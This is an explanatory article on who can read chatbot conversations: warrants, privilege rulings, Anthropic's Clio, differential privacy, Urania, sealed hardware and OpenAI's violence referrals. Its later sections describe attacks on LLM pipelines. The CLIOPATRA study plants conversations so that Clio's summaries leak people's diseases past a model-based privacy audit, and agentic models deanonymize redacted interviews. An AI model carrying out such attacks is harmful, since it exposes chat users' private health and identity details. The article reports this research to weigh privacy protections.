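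These counts exclude phone searches. They also exclude requests from private parties in lawsuits, which OpenAI handles separately. OpenAI (2026) says it will notify users before disclosing anything in a civil case, when notice is legally possible and appropriate. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows disclosure to governments only under valid legal process or in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The company also reports some users to the police on its own initiative.

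Investigators usually request the chats of someone they already suspect, but in a reverse search they start with the words and try to identify who wrote them. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant of this kind, which required OpenAI to use prompts to identify an unknown user. A chat can therefore draw investigators' attention to someone they did not previously suspect.

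### No privilege for a chatbot

Legal privilege lets people keep certain conversations, such as those with their lawyer, out of evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that conversations with AI need similar protection. Laura Abelson, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that courts are very unlikely to grant it unless lawmakers step in.

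The leading case concerns Bradley Heppner, a financial executive. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), he received a grand jury subpoena, used Claude to write reports on possible defenses, and later gave them to his lawyers. Prosecutors obtained the conversations by searching his devices under a warrant. On February 17, 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that the conversations were covered by neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use it. The lack of a request mattered because privilege can extend to an outside expert who helps a lawyer advise a client, as the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2026) explains.

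The same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan decided the other way in an employment discrimination case. The plaintiff, Sohyon Warner, had no lawyer and used ChatGPT to help prepare her filings. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the judge held that her questions and the chatbot's answers were protected work product.

Even that ruling would do little for most people who confide in a chatbot. It covers preparation for a lawsuit, so it would not protect someone who told a chatbot about drinking or an affair and later faced a custody dispute. Some American lawyers have begun telling clients not to treat chatbots as confidants when their freedom or liability is at stake, according to a Reuters report quoted in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026).

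### Employers, advertisers, links and memory

An employer usually controls the chatbot accounts it provides. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* notes that Anthropic gives some workplace administrators tools to see chats and files. An employee who asks a chatbot about depression through a work account may therefore be telling the employer, even if the AI company stops its own staff from reading the chat.

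Former employers can get chats through the courts. In a Michigan case that Waldvogel and De Vynck describe, a company sued a tire salesman, alleging that he had solicited its customers for a rival. To show openness, his lawyer volunteered to have his devices searched. The company found that during the lawsuit he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. In August 2026 the judge ordered him to pay some of the company's legal fees, ruling that his conduct was compelling evidence that he had deliberately withheld information.

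There is less evidence on advertising. The Washington Post reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not share conversations with third-party advertisers or sell them data. A company could keep that promise and still use conversations itself to choose which advertisements to show. According to OraCore's *OpenAI’s June 2026 push spans agents, payments, and legal heat* (2026), 42 states are investigating OpenAI and have demanded information on advertising, data retention and health data. The investigation does not show that the company misused anyone's chats.

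Users can also expose a conversation by accident. In 2025, search engines listed shared ChatGPT conversations, so strangers could find text that people thought they were sending only to a friend. Removing a page from search results does not delete copies that people have already made.

When a chatbot has memory, something a user discloses in one conversation can affect later ones, where the user might not expect it. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can consult them in later conversations, so that a harmless-looking question from someone who recently mentioned suicide gets a more careful answer. The company keeps the notes for a limited time and says they do not serve as general memory.

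Such a note could save a life, but it is also a new sensitive record. A stranger could learn from one sentence what they would otherwise have to read months of chat to find. The note can also be wrong. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, and a mistaken note about someone's state of mind could affect several later conversations.

### People who never agreed

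Most people cannot describe their troubles without describing someone else. R.K.C.'s father did not choose to have his remark quoted to a chatbot or in a court filing. Participants in *Tailored to you* spent five days discussing boundaries and strained relationships, and they could ask to have their data permanently removed. The friends and relatives they discussed were not given that option.

The same problem arises with company logs. A company can notify a user about a legal demand, but it may not know who the user's sister is or how to reach her. She cannot delete the chat, opt out of its use in training or correct the information about her. If each user in the invented example had described two other people, the provider's ten million logs would hold sensitive information about as many as 30 million people.

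Exposure can also protect the person described. In Florida, Darren Zhou repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. Waldvogel and De Vynck report that OpenAI contacted the FBI and that local police used the forwarded information to identify her. Police also learned that Zhou had been sending her anonymous messages. In August 2026, he pleaded guilty to charges arising from the threats. Although the woman had not agreed to appear in his chats either, it was strongly in her interest that someone read them.

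### What people might otherwise tell nobody

Some users would tell no one if they didn't confide in a chatbot that stores their conversations. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how serious her condition was. She had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry, in conversations that fill nearly 1,800 pages.

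Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If so, confiding in it replaced a disclosure that might have brought help. But without the chatbot, she might have told nobody. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, though it is unclear whether she called it. A single case cannot settle whether she would have told someone else, and the log records only what she said to the chatbot.

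Many of Zhang and colleagues' respondents said chatbots gave them emotional support, eased their loneliness and improved their moods, although some also described dependence and withdrawal from other people. In the survey, more intensive chatbot use overall was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot, and the program reported a decline in loneliness. Psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that many people feel they would burden others with their struggles, and that a free, nonjudgmental listener who is always available is obviously appealing.

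Logs can also reveal danger that nobody in a person's life has noticed. No therapist or relative could watch hundreds of millions of people for signs of it. Anthropic uses software to scan active Claude conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm and direct users to support. OpenAI has introduced parental controls and, in February 2026, announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

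A warning sign in a chat log helps only if it leads to action in time. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the parental alerts had failed, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. Holly Wilcox, who directs the suicide prevention center at the Johns Hopkins public health school, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a connection to a trained human, which current chatbots do not provide.

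Rottenberg's conversations were discovered months after her death, when her best friend asked to see her laptop. If she had used a temporary chat, or deleted the conversations as privacy advice often recommends, fewer people could have read her private thoughts, but her family might never have learned what she had been going through.

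## Finding patterns in conversations without reading them

With aggregate analysis, a company can find out how many people talk to its chatbot about drinking or suicide while its staff see only the totals, instead of reading thousands of logs. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built for this and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. The paper gives enough detail for outsiders to build a copy and attack it, so more is known about this system's weaknesses than about those of competing systems.

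### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Tom, a paramedic in the small coastal town of Wexcombe, writes to Claude after a night shift. He has been drinking before work since his brother Neil drowned in March, and only his ex-wife knows. He asks how to cut down without his employer finding out. Later in the conversation, he asks for help with an email about when he can see his children.

First, a model reads the whole conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants and which language they are using. It is told to leave out names and other identifying details. It might write, "The user wants advice on drinking less while working in emergency services." This summary leaves out Tom's name and town, but also the drowning and the ex-wife, so an analyst could not later use it to study how often heavy drinking follows a death.

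Software then converts the sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means sorts the sentences into groups around central points, placing Tom's with those of other people who want to drink less. Each conversation goes into only one group, so the email about his children does not appear in the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10 percent of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics.

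Clio next drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. If Tom and two colleagues had formed their own group, nobody would learn that it existed. Anthropic also merges some small groups, which keeps their conversations in the count but makes it less clear what they were about.

For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the one-sentence descriptions and writes a title and a short summary, again leaving out private information. Tom's group might be titled "Advise people on cutting down on alcohol". The title and summary don't mention his line of work because most people in the group have other jobs, and the description of his conversation may not be in the sample.

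Finally, a model audits each summary, rating how well it protects privacy from 1 (it could identify one person) to 5 (it could identify nobody). Clio removes groups whose summaries contain private information. If a summary still contained the town's name, "Wexcombe", Clio should remove the whole group, and the analyst would lose a real pattern.

Clio also arranges the groups under broader headings, such as health advice. The analyst sees headings, titles and counts, with Tom counted among perhaps several hundred people. Anthropic says Claude carries out the analysis without human analysts. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. Clio doesn't change how long Tom's original conversation stays on Anthropic's servers, because it limits only what people can learn from its results.

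### What Clio found and how accurate it was

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million conversations from October 2024 with the free and Pro versions of Claude. More than 10 percent were about developing web and mobile apps. Writing, research and education each made up between 6 and 10 percent. The thousands of smaller groups included conversations in which people asked Claude to interpret their dreams or run their fantasy games. In a separate comparison of languages, conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about elder care.

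To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio placed 94 percent under the right subject, compared with 5 percent expected from random guessing. On a second artificial set, about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84 percent. Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left some out and tended to keep the most harmful. Unlike Clio's normal use, this check required people to read real conversations.

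These figures apply to what a conversation is about. Anthropic warns that the tests did not cover questions about a user's emotional state, so they are weak evidence of how well Clio can count lonely or desperate users. Clio's labels tend to exaggerate harm. It may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", and Claude will find a problem in every conversation if instructed to. Two runs on the same data will produce different groups, so a small difference in group size may mean nothing.

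Outside researchers ran into these problems in 2026, when Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. The teams received only categories and percentages. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The teams could try out questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but its users ask for different things than Claude's users do, and some questions that worked there failed on Claude's data.

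### From patterns back to accounts

Some abuse is visible only across many conversations. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic banned them. Clio also found accounts that used one identical, complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Anthropic ran Clio again when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections, to look for misuse it had not anticipated.

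Clio can also reveal mistakes in the software that automatically flags conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared the average rating in each group with the share the software had flagged. The two mostly rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). Where they differed, one of them was probably wrong. The software flagged harmless requests for help with résumés, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. It often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

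For this safety work, Anthropic switches off Clio's main protections. It keeps small groups of conversations, skips the privacy audit and lets results be traced to individual accounts. A small number of authorized staff can see the results, and designated reviewers can open conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged. Tamkin and colleagues write that the company does not automatically act against accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

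Whether promises about Clio hold therefore depends on what Anthropic is using it for. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells users that employees get no access to raw conversations and that the system never analyzes a specific person's behavior. That is true of research runs, in which an analyst cannot trace a title about alcohol to Tom. In a safety run, authorized staff could trace his account if Clio placed his conversation in a suspicious group, although it is unlikely to place a request for help with drinking there. In the 2026 research program, Anthropic gave its safety team only aggregate data about categories that showed misuse.

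### Why removing names is not enough

Deleting the names and publishing the rest would be simpler, but it wouldn't protect Tom. Few towns have a paramedic whose brother drowned in March, so his neighbors would recognize him. Even ordinary facts can identify people when combined. ZIP code, gender and date of birth were enough to single out about 87 percent of Americans, according to an estimate from 2000.

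AI models have made it much cheaper to match a story to a person. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined interviews about how professionals use AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work. Li used a model that could search the web to link six of these to specific publications, some of which had only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

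A later attempt on all 1,250 interviews produced 43 matches, or 3.4 percent, but nobody outside Anthropic had a list of the true identities to check them against. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) therefore created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models correctly identified the person in 47 to 48 percent of these interviews. Wen and Li then masked names and similar identifiers in a sample of interviews where models had already identified the person, and at least one model still did so in 85.3 percent of the sample. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

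These rates are probably too high for ordinary chatbot users, most of whom have less information about them online. An intimate story may also be harder for a stranger to trace than a research project, because nobody has published it, but it may be easier for people who know the user. Tom's ex-wife would not need a search engine to recognize his story, and he has most reason to fear what she, his employer and his neighbors think of him.

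### Private details in the summaries

Clio publishes summaries of groups rather than individual stories, which should protect Tom much better. Tamkin and colleagues had a model look for private information at each stage of a run on 5,000 conversations. It found some in about 10 percent of the original conversations and 1.5 percent of the individual summaries, but in none of the group summaries that analysts see. In a separate test on 1,237 examples, the model judged correctly 98 percent of the time whether a text protected privacy. In 2026, specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from summaries that Anthropic was about to publish. They failed, though they did link one group to a popular open-source software project.

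Those tests looked for leaks in ordinary use. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what a determined attacker could extract by planting conversations among those that Clio analyzes. They attacked their own copy of the system, using artificial medical chats mixed with about 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the person's disease.

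When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39 percent of the test chats. A model that guessed from the known facts alone was right for 22 percent, so the summaries accounted for less than half of the attacker's successes. But an attacker who answered only when a summary seemed to reveal the disease gave answers for 17 percent of the chats and was right every time. The study's headline figure of 65 percent comes from a copy that ran on Qwen models, for which Anthropic had not designed Clio's instructions.

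The risk fell as the pool grew. With 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the Claude version revealed 2 percent of the diseases, and those answers were still all correct. Across all the model families, the built-in audit flagged none of 163 summaries from which the attacker had learned a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible privacy rating. The model's stated reasons for its ratings included the absence of names and places, although age, gender and symptoms together were enough to identify the target.

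Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, then get past automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance. Anthropic's published analysis covers planted conversations and malicious researchers separately, but not in combination.

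For any one user, the danger is probably small. Annamalai and colleagues used artificial targets, and their largest pool was smaller than the samples in Anthropic's 2026 studies. One of the researchers, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped design a competing system. Still, their results show that Clio's privacy layers can all fail at once. Most of the layers depend on a language model to identify private information, and planted conversations count toward the minimum group size.

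### Differential privacy

Dropping small groups can also fail to hide information about a single user, even when nobody has planted conversations. Anthropic describes a group of 100 conversations in which 70 percent of users show low frustration and 29 percent medium. Even if the system hides the last category for being too small, anyone who sees the other two percentages can work out that one user was highly frustrated.

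Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to results before anyone sees them. Let x and x′ be two collections of conversations that are identical except that one contains a single extra conversation. Let M be the method that produces the published result, and E any set of results it might produce. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair and every E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

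Adding or removing one conversation can only slightly change the probability of any result. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the size of that change, and a smaller ε means stricter privacy. The parameter δ (delta) is a tiny allowance, such as one in 100,000, for cases that exceed the limit.

Suppose 40 conversations in a sample, including Tom's, concern drinking and shift work. Without his, there would be 39. Before publishing the count, the system adds a random whole number, which can be negative. The chance of adding 0 is 1/3, the chances of adding 1 and of subtracting 1 are 1/6 each, and each further step in either direction halves the chance.

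| Published count | Chance with Tom's conversation | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 39 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 40 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 41 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 42 | 1/12 | 1/24 |

In every row, one chance is exactly twice the other, so e^ε is 2, ε is about 0.69, and δ is zero. If Tom's ex-wife initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that his conversation was in the sample, even a published count of 42 could raise her estimate to only 67 percent. That limit holds even if she knows every other conversation in the sample and has the best AI models. The count is still useful because it is within three of the true number about 92 percent of the time.

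The protection weakens with repetition. If Tom had ten such conversations, the chances with and without all of them could differ by a factor of 1,024, which is ten 2s multiplied together. The same happens if a company publishes ten results about one conversation, each with its own noise. Differential privacy also does not stop people from drawing general conclusions. If a study found that most paramedics drink before work, Tom's employer might suspect him even if he had never used a chatbot.

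### What Urania guarantees and what it gives up

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to chatbot conversations at Google. Like Clio, Urania groups conversations by meaning, but it adds noise both when choosing the groups' centers and when estimating their sizes. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of around 200. Tom's might be "alcohol", "work" and "grief". Urania counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common. The model that writes the group's summary receives only those keywords.

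The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model recognizing private information. Even if the first model wrongly picked a revealing word from the list, the noise would limit how much Tom's choice of words could affect the result. In Clio, by contrast, a private detail left in a single summary can reach the analyst.

Urania's results lose detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on a public set of conversations and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. The ε values in the table are totals for all of Urania's steps, including the choice of keywords.

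| Privacy setting | Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 8 | 27.1% |
| High | 5 | 7.8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high setting. Moving from very low to low removed only 11 percent of the summaries but 36 percent of the topics found. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. A model chose Urania's remaining summaries over the ordinary ones 62 to 70 percent of the time, though it gave both very low marks for how well they described the original conversations.

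Even the high setting gives a weaker guarantee than the one in Tom's example. With an ε of 5, one conversation could make a result up to 148 times as likely. This is the worst case, and most actual leaks would be much smaller. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with an ε of 25, which offers very little formal protection. With Claude models, the attacker's confident answers were right 48 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent against Clio. Noise sometimes made a summary mention a disease that appeared in none of the conversations, so the attacker could no longer trust what it found.

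Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Urania protects single conversations, so its protection is weaker for someone who confides in a chatbot every night and has hundreds of them. It also covers only the published summaries, and Google still holds the logs. Google has nevertheless used Urania on more than public test data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes using it to study what people ask Google's models to do with images.

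Newer work tries to recover some of the lost detail. *SHIP* (2026) compares several differentially private methods and notes that most earlier ones publish each attribute separately. An analyst might learn how many conversations concern alcohol and how many users sound distressed, but not how many conversations involve both.

### Hiding individuals and finding rare cases

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious cases, such as a single example of extreme misuse. Clio is designed to leave out groups of conversations below a minimum size, so it omits the details that often matter most to anyone looking for danger.

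The definition of differential privacy limits how reliably a system can detect a plan that one person describes in one conversation. Suppose a system raises an alarm when someone describes a planned attack, and let p be the chance of a false alarm when nobody has. If one person then describes such a plan, the chance of an alarm is at most e^ε × p + δ. With an ε of 0.69, a negligible δ and a false-alarm chance of 1 in 10,000, the system would catch the plan at most 2 times in 10,000. Even with an ε of 5, it would catch it less than 1.5 percent of the time. Better models cannot raise this limit, because a result that reliably revealed one person's plan would also reveal that person's conversation.

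Counts can still track dangers that many people share. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, or about 1,500 people in a sample of a million. Noise of a few units would hardly change that count, so a company could see whether it rose after a new model came out, provided its software could recognize the signs. The company could not tell which 1,500 people needed help. Nor would a total have identified Darren Zhou, whose threats against his former girlfriend OpenAI reported to the FBI.

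Small communities can also be missing from the results. Conversations about a rare illness or a problem specific to speakers of a minority language may never form a group large enough to publish, even though the people affected may have few others to confide in. An analyst who sees no such group cannot conclude that the problem doesn't exist.

A company can see more by lowering the thresholds or adding less noise, but doing so exposes the people in the smallest groups. Anthropic handles this by running Clio with strong protections for research and without them for safety. It can find rare abuse this way only because it can still open the logs.

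### When the company cannot read the chats

Some designs take away that ability, most directly by running the model on the user's own phone or computer, so that the conversation never reaches the company. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that models small enough to process text on a phone do worse work and can slow the device down. The text may also remain on the phone, which is where the police found Ryan Schaefer's questions to ChatGPT.

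A larger model can run on a company's server inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the people who operate the machine can't read it. Before sending a message, the user's device requests a signed proof from the hardware showing which program it is running. If the program is approved, the device encrypts the message so that only that program can read it. The model computes its reply inside the protected environment, and the company's staff see only encrypted data.

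*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) lists systems of this kind from Apple, Google and Meta, and notes that they differ in what they guarantee and in how much outsiders can inspect. Meta brought the idea to a popular chatbot with Incognito Chat, which it announced for WhatsApp and its Meta AI app on May 13, 2026 (Reuters, *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta promises in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that even it cannot read these conversations, that it does not save them and that they disappear by default. WhatsApp can still see that someone opened an Incognito Chat (ChatAI, *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately*, 2026).

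Users have to trust that the sealed hardware works as described. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 parts of Meta's outside verification system in May. Thirty were still in their initial state, and nobody had set up the other ten. This raises doubts about whether outsiders could check the system at the time, but it is not evidence that Meta could read the chats.

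Sealing the chats also makes it harder to check the chatbot. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinize an AI system if even its company cannot see what users asked. Researchers can still send the chatbot test conversations, and users can share replies that alarmed them. Software inside the sealed hardware can also refuse a dangerous request or show a crisis line without alerting anyone.

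Companies can study sealed conversations in aggregate. Google already does something similar with text from people's devices. In the system that Cheu and colleagues describe, the device encrypts the text and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. A small language model then sorts each text by topic, and another program totals the results and adds differentially private noise. Only the noisy totals leave the sealed hardware. Google has used this system to learn what kinds of recordings people transcribe with its Recorder app. The code is public, so outsiders can check what happens to the data without Google's cooperation.

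The system's operator might still learn something from the length of the encrypted data or the time a program takes to process it, and Cheu and colleagues have not yet prevented such leaks. Users must also trust the maker of the chips not to collude with the company. And because the noise protects each upload separately, someone who sends many uploads gets weaker protection, as in Urania.

Nobody at the company can review a sealed conversation after something goes wrong. Sophie Rottenberg's family learned what she had told ChatGPT because the log still existed. If she had used a sealed chat that disappeared, her family could not have read it, and neither the company nor outside investigators could have examined the chatbot's replies.

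A company could program sealed hardware to release a conversation if software inside it detected a serious threat to someone's life. If the code were public, outsiders could check what triggers a release. But users' privacy would depend on how often the software misclassified dark jokes or fiction as threats.

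## Flagging dangerous conversations and reporting users to the police

Software that only counts conversations cannot identify a user who is planning an attack. To do that, a company has to check conversations individually and let its staff read some of them. If they judge the danger serious enough, the company can make a referral, which means reporting the user to the police or another authority on its own initiative. On April 28, 2026, OpenAI described how it does this, eleven weeks after a user it had banned but not reported carried out a school shooting in Canada.

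### From a flag to a referral

Suppose Paul tells ChatGPT over several nights that his landlord deserves to burn, then asks how long a fire engine would take to reach an isolated farmhouse. He might be venting his anger, researching a crime novel or planning arson.

OpenAI's software examines both what Paul writes and how he behaves. OpenAI points out that a single message may seem harmless even when the pattern across a long conversation, or several conversations, is more worrying. For example, Paul's question about the fire engine means little without his remarks about the landlord.

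OpenAI built part of this system after an attack it had missed. On January 1, 2025, a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck packed with explosive material outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the blast injured seven people. After police identified him, an OpenAI investigator looked him up and found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and guns five days earlier. According to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), the company then created an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, which alerts staff when a user's conversations seem to be getting more alarming.

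Trained reviewers look at the flagged passage, the conversation around it, and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user has broken the rules, or pass the case on. If Paul had spent the previous week asking about chapter lengths and his detective's backstory, a reviewer would probably dismiss the flag.

Staff investigate a limited number of cases in more depth, assessing the risk against structured criteria that OpenAI has not published. Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones.

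OpenAI bans most users who break its rules on violence. It disables the account, may ban the person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. If a teenager has linked their account to a parent's, OpenAI may also tell the parent about signs of acute distress, but it does not show them the conversation. In April, the company was about to extend these notices to adult users' trusted contacts.

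OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. A risk may meet only one of these criteria. For example, a detailed plan for next year may be credible but not imminent. OpenAI says its criteria are flexible because a user may be dangerous without stating the target, method and time.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a milder response that does not require involving the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not defined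 the warning signs that lead to stricter treatment.

### What other companies disclose

Anthropic's process looks similar from the outside. In a Florida case in autumn 2026, its software flagged a user's messages, a team of people read them, and the company contacted the police. But Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, points out that Anthropic's policies state only what the company may do. They do not specify who decides, how fast, what level of danger leads to a report, or what happens to the conversations that reviewers read and decide not to report.

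OpenAI gives more detail but doesn't explain what counts as "imminent and credible." Neither company has published enough for an outsider to predict whether Paul's conversation would reach the police.

Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told The New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that when assessing a threat his team looks into where the user lives, what they have posted on Yahoo and other platforms, and whether they seem able to carry out the threat. This improves the decision, but it also means that a worrying message can lead a company to investigate much of someone's life beyond the message.

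Some chatbots allow no such investigation. If Meta's Incognito Chat works as promised, the company's staff have nothing to review.

### Danger to others and danger to oneself

If Paul had written that he wanted to die, OpenAI would have handled the conversation differently. ChatGPT would have shown him local crisis services and encouraged him to contact a professional or someone he trusts. In the most serious cases, it would have directed him to emergency help. The company's stated rule for calling the police covers only harm to others. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes the same distinction between self-harm and harm to others in 2025. OpenAI said that August that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

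There are good reasons for the difference. Paul's landlord cannot protect himself from a plan he knows nothing about, while a suicidal user is already in the conversation and can accept help there. An unannounced police visit may frighten someone in crisis or make the situation more dangerous. A suicidal person who expects such a visit may also tell the chatbot nothing.

An estimated 1,350,000 OpenAI users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If OpenAI reported even one in a hundred of them, the police would receive 13,500 reports a week.

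The main argument against the division is that a crisis line only helps people who call it, and someone in crisis may be in no state to call. Sophie Rottenberg may never have called the one ChatGPT recommended to her.

The two dangers also overlap. Livelsberger killed himself with a shot that also set off the explosion, and the Canadian school shooter killed herself after killing others. Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* describes a Connecticut man who confided paranoid beliefs to ChatGPT, killed his mother and then killed himself. A reviewer who treats a message as only a suicide risk might overlook the danger to someone else.

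OpenAI makes an exception for minors. Altman wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 was suicidal, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. The system for alerting parents may not work reliably. In October 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. The accounts were new, so the software had little history to use, but the testers' messages were explicit.

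### The arithmetic of rare events

Even very accurate software produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. The following rates are invented because companies do not publish real ones.

Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users and 900 of them are planning violence. The software flags 90 percent of these 900 and 0.01 percent of everyone else. Reviewers then read every flagged conversation. They keep 80 percent of the cases that involve a real plan and 1 percent of those that do not.

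| Stage | Users planning violence | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 900 | 899,999,100 |
| Software flags | 810 | about 90,000 |
| Reviewers keep | 648 | about 900 |

The software is wrong about only one innocent user in 10,000, yet only about one flag in 112 is correct:

810 / (810 + 90,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Catching more of the planners would barely help. If the software caught all 900, the share of correct flags would rise only to 1 percent. If instead it wrongly flagged only one innocent user in 100,000, there would be about 9,000 false flags and the share would rise to about 8 percent.

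Human review raises the share of correct cases from 0.9 to 42 percent. But if the company reported everyone the reviewers kept, more than half of its reports would be about people who had planned nothing. The process would also miss 252 of the 900 planners. The software would fail to flag 90 of them, and reviewers would dismiss the other 162 after reading their conversations.

Reviewers could be stricter about what they report. Suppose they kept only half of the real plans and 0.1 percent of the false alarms.

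| | Original reviewers | Stricter reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 648 | 405 |
| Mistaken reports | 900 | 90 |
| Planners not reported | 252 | 495 |

The stricter reviewers would spare 810 innocent people a report to the police but leave 243 more planners unreported. Which result is better is a matter of judgment that depends on how many of those planners would have attacked someone, what the police would have done about them, and how much harm a mistaken report causes.

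At ten minutes each, the 90,810 flags in the example would also take about 15,000 hours to read, or a year's work for about eight people. If that many arrived every week, the company would need roughly 400 full-time readers. OpenAI's small team could not keep up with that volume.

The example probably overstates how accurate the reviewers would be. The conversations that the software wrongly flags are likely to be the ones that look most like real plans, so reviewers may find them hard to judge too. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told The New York Times that people write fiction, act out fantasies, or invent believable threats to see how a chatbot responds. He also said that a chat can be easier to judge than a search query because it contains much more text. But Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder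 guide* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, that current models cannot reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm.

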